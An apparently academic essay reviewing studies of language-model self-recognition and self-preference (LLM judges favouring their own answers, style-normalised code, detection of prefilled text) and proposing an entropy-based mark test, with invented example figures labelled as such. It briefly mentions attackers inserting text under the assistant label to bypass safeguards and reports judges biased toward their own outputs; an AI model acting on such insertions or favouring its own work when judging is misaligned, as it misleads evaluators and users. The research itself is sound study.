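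Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that the two answers still disagreed about the question. With no difference in style to go on, a judge picks the answer it agrees with, which is nearly always its own. This is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in using question-answering to study self-recognition. A model asked which of two answers it wrote can work out what it would have said and choose the answer that matches. A person could similarly identify their own exam paper from the answers, without looking at the handwriting.

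Judges may also mark down whichever answer has been altered, which would explain both experiments. The judge favoured its own answer less after the researchers edited it in the first experiment, and favoured the rival's answer less after they had it rewritten in the second. The third-party control makes this explanation unlikely for the synonym edits, but Mahbub and Feng report no such control for the paraphrases, and they say they did not test altering both answers.

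One experiment set style against content by having the judge model and its rival each write a reason for the option the other had chosen. The judge then saw its own option with the rival's reason, and the rival's option with its own reason. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when the reason beside it was their own. The weaker judges became less accurate. A larger model's own wording can therefore sometimes outweigh its original choice, although the model may also favour its own reasons for their content, since they are the ones it would generate.

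In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. They measured self-preference as the percentage of comparisons that a judge awarded to its own answers minus the percentage that a panel of other strong models awarded to those same answers.

| Judge | New style | Self-preference before | Self-preference after |
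|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Self-preference fell in all four judges, so the reduction does not depend on altering only one side. Between about 40% and 70% of the self-preference remained, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may explain what was left. Their evidence that rewriting preserved the content is weak, consisting mainly of a plot in which the original and rewritten answers overlap. The smaller differences, under two percentage points on 500 questions, are also too small to mean much.

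If the remaining self-preference comes from content, it should be weak when both texts convey the same facts. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found this in older data from two experiments on models dating from 2024 or earlier. In one, five models chose between a model's and a person's description of the same product, research paper or film. All five tended to prefer descriptions by models, but their extra preference for their own was only 1.9 percentage points, not distinguishable from zero. In the other, models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written, and the extra preference was 14.8 points. Żatuchin points out that a passage a model writes for itself repeats what it already believes, so this experiment cannot separate a preference for its own text from a preference for text it agrees with. The preference for text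 by related models was about as large, which is another reason not to interpret the result as self-recognition.

### Taking the style out of computer code

Code avoids much of the problem with opinions because two correct programs for the same task do the same thing. An experimenter can also remove much of a program's style and then run the program to check that it still works.

In a small experiment, Mahbub and Feng had a third model restyle programs written by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B without changing what the programs output. They then asked each Llama to compare its incorrect program with a correct one by another model. The Llamas' accuracy as judges rose in eight of twelve comparisons and fell in none. Self-recognition fell in seven, rose in two and stayed the same in three. Many of the comparisons seem to rest on only a handful of programs, so the individual results are weak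 evidence.

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested five models in a larger study: DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. When they showed a model one program and asked whether it had written the program, balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations of model and programming benchmark. GPT-5 did not claim to have written any of the 1,668 programs it was shown.

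When the models had to choose between two programs, their scores ranged from 29% to 84%, and program length accounted for most of this variation. Across 14 pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at r = 0.93 with how often its own program was the longer one. Claude Haiku identified its own program 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek, whose programs were nearly always shorter, but only 31.5% of the time against GPT-5, whose programs were usually longer. GPT-5 scored 81.9% against Grok, but this is not good evidence of self-recognition, because Barkhordar and Thapa found that always choosing the longer program scored 97.5%.

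They then normalised the programs by deleting the comments, docstrings (descriptions of what a function does) and type hints (notes on what kind of data it takes), and renaming the local variables v0, v1 and so on. Every model's programs passed the same tests as before. The table shows the results of repeating four of the pairwise tests.

| Model choosing its own program | Rival | Original code | Normalised code | Best simple rule on normalised code |
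|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 45.2% | 85.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 45.3% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5% | 56.5% | 85.9% |

After normalisation, GPT-5's apparent ability to recognise its own programs disappeared. DeepSeek's score rose, because normalisation removed the documentation that had led it to misidentify GPT-5's programs as its own. Both models had lost their cues, and their scores moved towards chance. A researcher who expected an alteration only to lower scores would have misread DeepSeek's higher score as better recognition.

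Barkhordar and Thapa repeated twelve tests, including some in which a model had to say which program a named model had written. Ten results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The other two were below chance, and both followed a difference in length that normalisation had not removed. The ten results near chance do not rule out some remaining ability, since the margins of error extend up to 14 percentage points from 50%.

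The normalised code still contained plenty of information about its author. A simple classifier that Barkhordar and Thapa trained on short sequences of characters picked the right program 93–96% of the time in pairs involving GPT-5, and 58–83% of the time in other pairs. GPT-5 could also have used the remaining length difference, but did not. The models had apparently relied on a few obvious features, mainly length and documentation, and could not use others when these were gone.

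Some models could tell two styles apart but attributed them to the wrong models, which is discrimination without recognition. In an unusually clear case, GPT-5.3-Codex was given two original programs, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and correctly identified Opus's program only 7.8% of the time, far below chance. Opus rarely writes docstrings under these instructions, but Claude Haiku nearly always does, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have associated Claude with the wrong coding style.

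The one clear case of self-preference also depended on style. Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, 11.8 percentage points more often than Gemini chose Haiku's program when judging the same pairs. After normalisation, the difference fell to −1.1 points. Haiku also favoured documented programs when it had written neither, so its apparent self-preference was probably a preference for documentation.

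GPT-5 was the only leading model among the five main ones, and it has several successors, so newer models may do better. The alteration also differs from Horowitz's, which added an odour to the dogs' urine and left the original odour in place. Normalisation removes the parts of the code that are most characteristic of its author, which is more like filtering most of a dog's smell out of its urine and then finding that the dog no longer reacts to it.

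### Noticing edits to earlier messages

In all these experiments, the model compares finished texts from outside the conversation. Altering something the model appears to have just said is a closer parallel to Gallup's mark. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* describes such experiments on eight models. The researchers asked trivial questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text into its reply or its reasoning. They then asked whether all of its earlier content was its own, and the model had to answer "me" or "not me".

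The model under test was told to argue for one of the options, and its answer became the inserted text. In some trials, another model then rephrased this text without changing its position or arguments. The label also stayed the same, so this design isolates style better than most.

Rephrasing multiplied the odds that a model would answer "not me" by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Rephrasing made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, whose answers depended more on whether the text argued against its usual preference. The other four models almost never answered "not me" in any of these conditions.

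The researchers also recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference after the inserted text. Changing the style of the text had little effect on this, but changing the direction of its argument had a large effect in all eight models. Measuring only what the models went on to say would have suggested that they were insensitive to a change of style, while asking only "me or not me" would have suggested that the Claude models were very sensitive to it.

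Some models accept even more extreme alterations when the text appears under the assistant label. The researchers had the inserted text rewritten as pirate talk, in capital letters with many exclamation marks, or in "uwu", a babyish internet style. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of trials in which each answered "not me".

| Model | Pirate | Capitals | Uwu |
|---|---|---|---|
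| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2 | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7 | 19.5 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3 | 1.0 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

DeepSeek accepted more than 2,000 passages of pirate talk as its own. It may have taken them for role-play, or it may rely entirely on the label. Sonnet and Opus rejected nearly all the pirate passages, but this is weak evidence that they recognise their own style in particular, because pirate talk would be unusual for any AI assistant. The ordinary rephrasings are more informative because they still sound like an assistant, though not quite the same one.

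The models may still have been reacting to a lack of fit with the conversation. Opus often disowned inserted text that it had written itself, in up to 35% of trials when the text argued against its preference. When the researchers gave Opus five of its normal answers to imitate while writing the insertions, the figure fell to 6% or less. Opus was therefore comparing the text with how it normally answers that kind of question, and whether it had actually written the text made little difference.

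All of these answers came in response to a direct question. Horowitz's dogs were not asked anything, so the corresponding test for a model is whether it reacts to an alteration that nobody mentions. The researchers replaced one assistant message in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models about it. Several could tell the replaced messages from the originals, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, ranking them correctly 80% of the time. But when asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

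A model could still react to an alteration without mentioning it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model's output entropy rises after an unlikely word, and also after an opening that departs from what the model had planned to say. This is the closest thing to extra sniffing in any of these studies, because the response increases without anyone asking for it. But they did not test whether the same edit raises entropy more in the middle of a model's own text than in the middle of another model's.

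## Designing an odour-style test for a language model

A test that makes the same edit to a model's own text and to someone else's would supply the comparison missing from the dog study. Nobody appears to have run such a test with all the necessary controls. The design proposed below combines parts that researchers have published separately, and its worked examples use invented numbers.

### Earlier proposals

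*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) proposed a mirror test for text in which a program converses with an unknown partner and has to work out whether the partner is somebody else, a mimic or the program itself. The test has no equivalent of Gallup's dye, but including a mimic is useful because a program that relies only on similarity will mistake a good mimic for itself.

Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025), in *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, suggested a test they call "Chain-of-Thought Marking". A model would be given part of its own chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and part of another model's, and would have to tell them apart. Despite the test's name, both excerpts would be unaltered.

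Alavi and her co-authors ran a related test on five chatbots. Each answered ten questions and then had to find its own set of answers among the five. Claude, Gemini and Copilot scored 100%, ChatGPT-4 scored 50% and Perplexity scored 25%. Perplexity found its answers on the fourth guess, so each score seems to be one divided by the number of guesses in a single attempt. The researchers told the chatbots beforehand to write answers they could recognise later, so this was a test of leaving a signature, which is closer to the Mirror-Window Game than to Horowitz's experiment.

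The same paper describes an experiment on small image-recognition networks that comes closer to using a mark. A classifier received two lists of numbers taken from inside the networks and had to determine whether both came from the same network. It was always right, but the two lists in each "self" pair were identical, so checking for a match was enough. When the researchers replaced half of one list with numbers from the other network, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. The mixed list is a kind of modified self, although the classifier did the recognising rather than the network.

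Zhu and colleagues came closest to a mark test on text when they altered part of a model's story and had the model find the change. A full test also needs the same changes in stories the model did not write. In their results, models were worse at finding changes in longer stories, and worst when the changes were near the beginning or end, so the stories being compared must be equally long and have their changes at the same point.

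### The texts

Each of Horowitz's samples has a rough counterpart in text.

| Dog sample | Text given to the model |
|---|---|
| Self | The model's own text |
| Self-Modified | Its own text with a stylistic edit |
| Modified | Neutral text with the same kind of edit |
| Family | A sibling model's text |
| Family-Modified (missing from the dog study) | A sibling model's text with the edit |
| Other | A stranger model's text |
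| Other-Modified (missing from the dog study) | A stranger model's text with the edit |
| No equivalent | Sibling and stranger texts that the model finds as predictable as its own, with and without the edit |

A sibling is a model from the same developer, ideally one built on the same base model, and a stranger is a model from a different developer. Neither matches its dog counterpart exactly. A dog knows its housemate from living with it, whereas sibling models write alike because their developer trained them alike. A stranger's text may also be familiar, since text by popular chatbots is all over the web and has probably entered other models' training data. A stranger released after the tested model's training cutoff would be safer.

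Neutral text is also a compromise. Horowitz could put anise in water, but a style can only be added to words. An encyclopaedia entry written by people is about as neutral as text gets. The experimenter also needs to test the unedited entry, to measure what the edit adds.

The last row matters most because a model's own text is usually more predictable to it than other text, and that alone could explain any response to an edit. To find equally predictable texts, the experimenter can have the sibling and the stranger answer every request many times, calculate how predictable each answer is to the tested model, and keep the answers that come closest to the model's own. But if only the stranger's most predictable answers are kept, they may be unrepresentative, with many stock phrases. It is better to collect many of the model's own answers as well, and to take pairs from the range of predictability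 where the two sets overlap.

All the models answer the same requests, such as "Explain why bread rises", which keeps the topic constant. The experimenter then pairs answers of similar length and rated quality, because both affect which texts a model attributes to itself. The experimenter presents each text in a new conversation, under the assistant label, as the reply to the original request.

The whole test should then be run again under the user label. Kohda and colleagues separated cues in a similar way by showing cleaner wrasse photographs that combined their own face with a stranger's body, or the reverse. The fish attacked the pictures with a stranger's face but not those with their own. A model's own words in a user message, and a stranger's words in an assistant message, are composites of the same kind. A further version should leave out the request. *Emergent Introspective Awareness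 in Large Language Models* suggests that models compare a text with what they had intended to say, and without a request there is no intention to compare it with.

The models should also all write at a temperature of 1, which leaves their token probabilities unchanged. Programmers often lower this setting to make a model favour its most likely tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that at low temperatures even a base model's entropy falls as it writes, because unsurprising tokens accumulate, whereas at a temperature of 1 it stays roughly flat. At a lower temperature, low entropy on a model's own text could therefore be an effect of the setting.

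The experimenter edits the text by replacing two words near the middle with synonyms, as Mahbub and Feng did with judges' answers. The text after the second synonym is unchanged.

### Measuring the response

The response is the change in output entropy over the tokens that follow the edit, for example the sixth to the fifty-fifth. These tokens are identical in the plain and edited versions, so any difference in entropy must come from the two synonyms. The first five are left out because a synonym can change which words fit grammatically straight after it.

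The table shows what a positive result might look like. The figures are average entropies in nats, and all of them are invented.

| Text | Plain | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Sibling's, equally predictable | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Stranger's, equally predictable | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Stranger's, unselected | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

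The main result is the contrast between the model's own text and the stranger's equally predictable text:

(0.55 − 0.30) − (0.43 − 0.32) = 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14 nats

This is the contrast proposed for the dogs, with entropy in place of sniffing time.

Matching also avoids having to choose between absolute and percentage rises in entropy. Suppose an edit raises entropy from 0.30 to 0.45 nats on a model's own text and from 0.60 to 0.80 on a stranger's. The rise is larger in nats for the stranger's text (0.20 against 0.15) but larger in percentage terms for the model's own (50% against 33%), so an experimenter could report whichever looked better. When the plain texts start at nearly the same entropy, the larger rise in nats will usually also be the larger percentage rise.

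Matching whole texts is still not enough, because an edit can be a bigger surprise in one text than in another. The straight line that Asvin G. and Lindsey fitted implies that replacing a word changes the entropy at the next position by about

a × (surprise of the new word − surprise of the original word)

because the entropy before the word is the same either way. Suppose a is 0.2 and the synonym has a surprise of 3.5 nats in both texts. If the original word had a surprise of 0.5 nats in the model's own text and 1.5 in the stranger's, entropy will rise by 0.6 nats in the first and 0.4 in the second. This gives a contrast of 0.2 nats, larger than the one in the example, from a model that recognises nothing. The experimenter therefore has to match the surprise of the original words as well as that of the synonyms.

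The words after the edit raise the same problem. In its own text, the model chose them to follow the original word, so they may become less probable when a synonym replaces it. The experimenter can use a separate set of texts by other models to estimate how much entropy normally rises with surprise, and should subtract that amount from every score before calculating the contrast.

The test needs many texts, but they are easy to produce. If the contrast has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across requests, an average over 200 requests has a standard error of about 0.035, and a true contrast of 0.14 would be easy to detect. With ten requests, the number of dogs in Horowitz's most important comparison, the standard error would be 0.16, which is larger than the effect.

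### What each explanation predicts

Several rival explanations of the dogs' behaviour also apply to models. An edit might raise entropy by the same amount in any text, as anise might interest a dog wherever it is. Entropy might simply track how surprising the text is, as a dog might respond to a change in any familiar smell. Two other explanations apply only to models. They might respond to a change in the usual style of AI assistants or in the style of their own model family.

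The table gives the predicted contrast between the model's own text and each of the other texts. A plus sign means the edit should have a larger effect on the model's own text.

| Explanation | Neutral | Stranger's, unselected | Stranger's, equally predictable | Sibling's, equally predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit has the same effect everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in an assistant's usual style | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
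| Entropy follows surprise | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the model family's style | + | + | + | 0 |
| Self-recognition | + | + | + | + |

Each column excludes one more explanation than the one before. Most existing studies of models stop at the first or second column, because they compare a model's text with human text or with unselected text by other models. The last column is the hardest to pass, because two models built on the same base may write so similarly that their texts contain too little information to tell them apart. A zero would then reflect the texts more than the model. The experimenter should check for this by training a simple classifier on the texts. If the classifier can't tell the two models' texts apart, the comparison is uninformative.

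A serious objection to the matched texts is that if a model recognises its own text by how predictable it is, matching for predictability removes the cue that recognition depends on. It would be like testing whether people recognise their own faces using only photographs of their doubles. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give this kind of objection some support. They criticise mechanistic chauvinism, their term for the habit of dismissing a model's method because people do it differently. They think a method should be judged by whether it is robust and general. By that standard, a model can add if it uses an unfamiliar algorithm, but not if it looks up memorised sums.

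By that standard, predictability is a poor cue for self-recognition, because a model relying on it would treat the Lord's Prayer as its own. But it might work well enough among ordinary chatbot answers, so the experimenter should also report the comparison with unselected text. A model that passes only that comparison can distinguish its own text in everyday conditions, using a cue that other text can share.

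### Noticing a change or losing recognition

Horowitz's dogs might have sniffed their marked urine for longer because they no longer recognised it. A model could also fail to recognise its own altered text, and its entropy would rise whether it recognised the text or not. The level the entropy reaches helps to distinguish the two cases.

If the model no longer recognises an edited text as its own, it should respond to it as it would to any other equally predictable text, so the entropy should rise only to the level of the stranger's matched text. In the example, the model's own text starts 0.02 nats below the stranger's, so a loss of recognition could account for only 0.02 of the 0.14-nat contrast. The edited version ends 0.12 nats above the stranger's, which suggests that the model responds differently to a flaw in its own text than to a flaw in someone else's.

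As a second check, the experimenter can vary the size of the edit. The invented figures below are entropies at the measured tokens after the experimenter has replaced different numbers of earlier words.

| Words replaced | Stranger's matched text | Own text, if the model notices the change | Own text, if the model stops recognising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
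| 8 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the model notices the change, the entropy on its own text should rise above that on the stranger's after a small edit, then fall back to the same level once little of the original style remains. If the model merely stops recognising its text, the entropy should climb to the stranger's level and stay there. Testing only one edit size could miss the effect, because both explanations predict the same entropy after 32 replacements.

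This reasoning assumes that if a model doesn't recognise its own text, it treats that text the same way as equally predictable text by another author. That assumption is plausible but untested. A difference of 0.12 nats would be more convincing if it appeared at several edit sizes.

### Asking about the same texts

The experimenter should also ask the model at least two questions about every text: whether it wrote the text and whether anybody has changed it. Asking a fresh copy of the model each time keeps the questions from affecting the entropy measurement. Some models rarely say they wrote a text, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are more informative than the answers alone. If a model can reason before answering, the experimenter should test it both with and without reasoning.

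The experimenter could check for the quality heuristic by asking the model a third question, which text is better, and using only the pairs in which it rates the stranger's text as better.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model's reports of prefilling and its entropy depend on different internal mechanisms, so questioning the model and measuring its entropy may well give different results. Combining them into one score would hide any difference.

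Showing a model examples before a test can change the result. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study which found that people were better than language models at following deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. In a self-recognition test, the experimenter can safely show examples of the question format, but not labelled examples of the model's writing. Those can give away the answer, because any careful reader who had seen ten texts by Claude could pick out an eleventh.

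### Whether entropy is something the model does

In the dog test, the experimenter times how long the dog sniffs. In a test for a language model, the experimenter can calculate the entropy of the probabilities the model produces as it reads a text. No one would see these probabilities without that calculation, so they may be only a fact about the model and not a response to the text.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes an intermediate measure. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Psychologists take this as a sign that the floating object violates the babies' expectations. Looking is still behaviour, even though the babies aren't trying to communicate anything, and a model that reads a fixed text does nothing comparable.

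Entropy does affect behaviour once the model starts to write, because it determines how varied the next words will be. The experimenter can therefore stop each text a little after the edit and have the model continue it 50 times. If the edit matters more in the model's own text, it should make the continuations more varied there than in the stranger's. The model might also return to the original wording or comment on the change, though existing studies suggest comments will be rare.

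A closer equivalent of sniffing would let the model choose what to inspect. The experimenter could offer it two documents, ask for a short note on each, and allow a limited number of requests to view passages from either. Repeat requests for a passage would correspond to the dogs' return visits. The documents would need the same crossed design as before, because a model might reread any passage that contained an odd word. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) makes the general case for such methods. It draws on behavioural studies of animals instead of relying on models' self-reports, because models have learned from vast amounts of human writing and can produce convincing introspection from memory.

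Ackerman raises a different objection in *A Mirror Test For LLMs*. Developers train models to treat text under the assistant label as their own. If an experimenter marks such text and asks about it, he argues, the answer measures only how familiar the model is with its usual style. If the experimenter doesn't ask, the model's reaction shows only whether developers have trained it to watch for inserted text, which attackers use to bypass its safeguards.

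The design partly answers the second half of this objection. A model watching for inserted text should react to the stranger's text too, whether or not anyone has edited it, and the user-label version removes the reason to watch for insertions. The first half still holds, because a finished text is connected to its author only by its content and style, and a model without a record of writing it can judge only by these. A positive contrast would show that a model treats its own style as special, but it would take a test like Ackerman's game to show that the model can identify itself through its actions.

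### Changing the channel until the subject passes

Horowitz moved the mirror test from sight to smell because dogs had failed the original. The case for measuring entropy is similar, since models do poorly when asked directly whether they wrote a text. A sceptic could reply that a tester who keeps trying new versions of the test will eventually find one that almost anything passes.

The usual defence of such changes is the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is how well the subject displays it on a particular occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone complains that researchers seldom allow for this difference when comparing people with machines, and argues that they should, as in comparisons between species.

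Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply the distinction unevenly. When a model succeeds, critics readily suggest that it did so without the relevant ability, but when it fails, they take the failure at face value. Millière and Rathkopf call the second mistake auxiliary oversight. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a capable model fail:

- **Extra demands of the task.** A direct question may miss an ability that shows in the model's predictions, as in Hu and Levy's grammar tests.
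- **Too little computation.** A model may fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can reason first.
- **Interference.** A network may contain a good general method whose results another process disrupts, such as memorised answers.

All three could affect a model asked whether it wrote a text. A trained reluctance to claim authorship is a plausible case of interference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds the example of a base model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but may show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to different endings. Comparisons between base and post-trained models should therefore rely more on entropy than on answers.

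This shows only that a failure doesn't rule out an ability, not that the ability exists. If every failure can be blamed on the channel, no result counts against self-recognition. Kohda and colleagues come close to this position when they recommend repeating mirror tests in most species that have failed, using marks that matter to the animal. Their results with brown and blue marks justify the recommendation, but Kohda and colleagues don't say how many kinds of mark a species can fail with before the failures count as evidence against self-recognition.

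Trying several measures also raises the risk of a positive result by chance. Suppose a model cannot recognise its own text, and a researcher tries ten independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. The probability that at least one gives a positive result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Surprise, entropy, answers, internal states and continuations are already five measures, and each has many versions.

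Firestone's account of a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky shows how a change of channel can be fair. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore raised Nim with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered its grammar. Since signing doesn't require a voice, his failure was stronger evidence that chimpanzees have a limited ability to learn language. The change was fair because the researchers had a good reason for it before they knew the result, and the result could have gone either way.

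Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over analogies that suggests what counts as a good reason. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. This explanation is better than a general claim that models have a hidden ability, because it is specific and researchers can test it by giving models the tool and seeing whether their scores recover.

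By the same standard, Horowitz was justified in choosing smell, since dogs were well known to rely on it before her experiment. Choosing entropy is also justified to some extent, because Asvin G. and Lindsey had already found that it falls when post-trained models read their own text. Switching to a new internal measure only because a test of entropy had found nothing would not be justified.

The choice of edit needs a similar justification. Firestone describes research on how small a piece of a photograph can be before people stop recognising what it shows. The researchers selected the pieces using people, and found that people's accuracy dropped suddenly at a certain size while neural networks' accuracy declined gradually. This seemed to reveal a deep difference, but when another team selected pieces using the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped suddenly too. A synonym that seems striking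 to a person may likewise be one to which a model assigns a high probability, so the experimenter should select edits by their improbability under the model rather than by eye.

### Safeguards

The first safeguard is to choose the channel before seeing any results from the main test. The experimenter can try out different edits and measurements on a small set of texts, then discard those texts and publish the plan. The plan should specify the models, the edit, the tokens to measure, the main contrast and the result that would count as a failure. The experimenter can report other measures too, but good results on them don't turn a failed test into a pass.

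The experimenter should also include models that are expected to fail. The base version of each model is the best candidate, since Asvin G. and Lindsey found no sign of recognition in base models' entropy, and Ackerman and Panickssery found none in a base model's answers. Models with about 2 billion parameters are also candidates, because their entropy showed almost no effect. If any of these models show the same contrast as a large post-trained model, the most likely explanation is a fault in the matching, which the experimenter would have to rule out before concluding that the models have an ability nobody had noticed.

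A third model that wrote none of the texts should also read them. If the edits disturb its predictions more in the first model's text than in the stranger's, the first model's text may simply be more sensitive to editing.

A positive contrast then needs a causal test because, as Millière and Rathkopf also warn, a model may make little use of information that researchers can decode from it. The experimenter can adapt the removal and installation edits that Li and colleagues used for role labels. Using a separate set of texts, the experimenter would find the internal directions that distinguish the model's own text from equally predictable text by others, and then make three changes:

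1. Remove the difference while the model reads its own edited text. The extra rise in entropy should disappear, leaving about the same rise as on the stranger's text.
2. Install the difference while the model reads the stranger's edited text. The extra rise should now appear there.
3. Hold the internal representation of surprise constant while the model reads both. If the contrast disappears, the model was responding to predictability after all.

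Changes along random directions should have little effect, and the model should still answer unrelated questions correctly. Even if all three changes work as predicted, the directions might represent a style the model favours, regardless of who wrote the text. Installing them in texts of several different styles would help test this.

The test requires access to the model's full probabilities for every token and the ability to alter its internal states, so outside researchers can run it only on open-weight models. Developers could run it on their own commercial models.

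The number of models matters as much as the number of texts. Two hundred requests to one model can show how that model responds, just as two hundred patches of yellow snow could show how one dog, Jethro, responds. A claim about language models in general needs a range of models from different developers, each tested on its own text and the others'.
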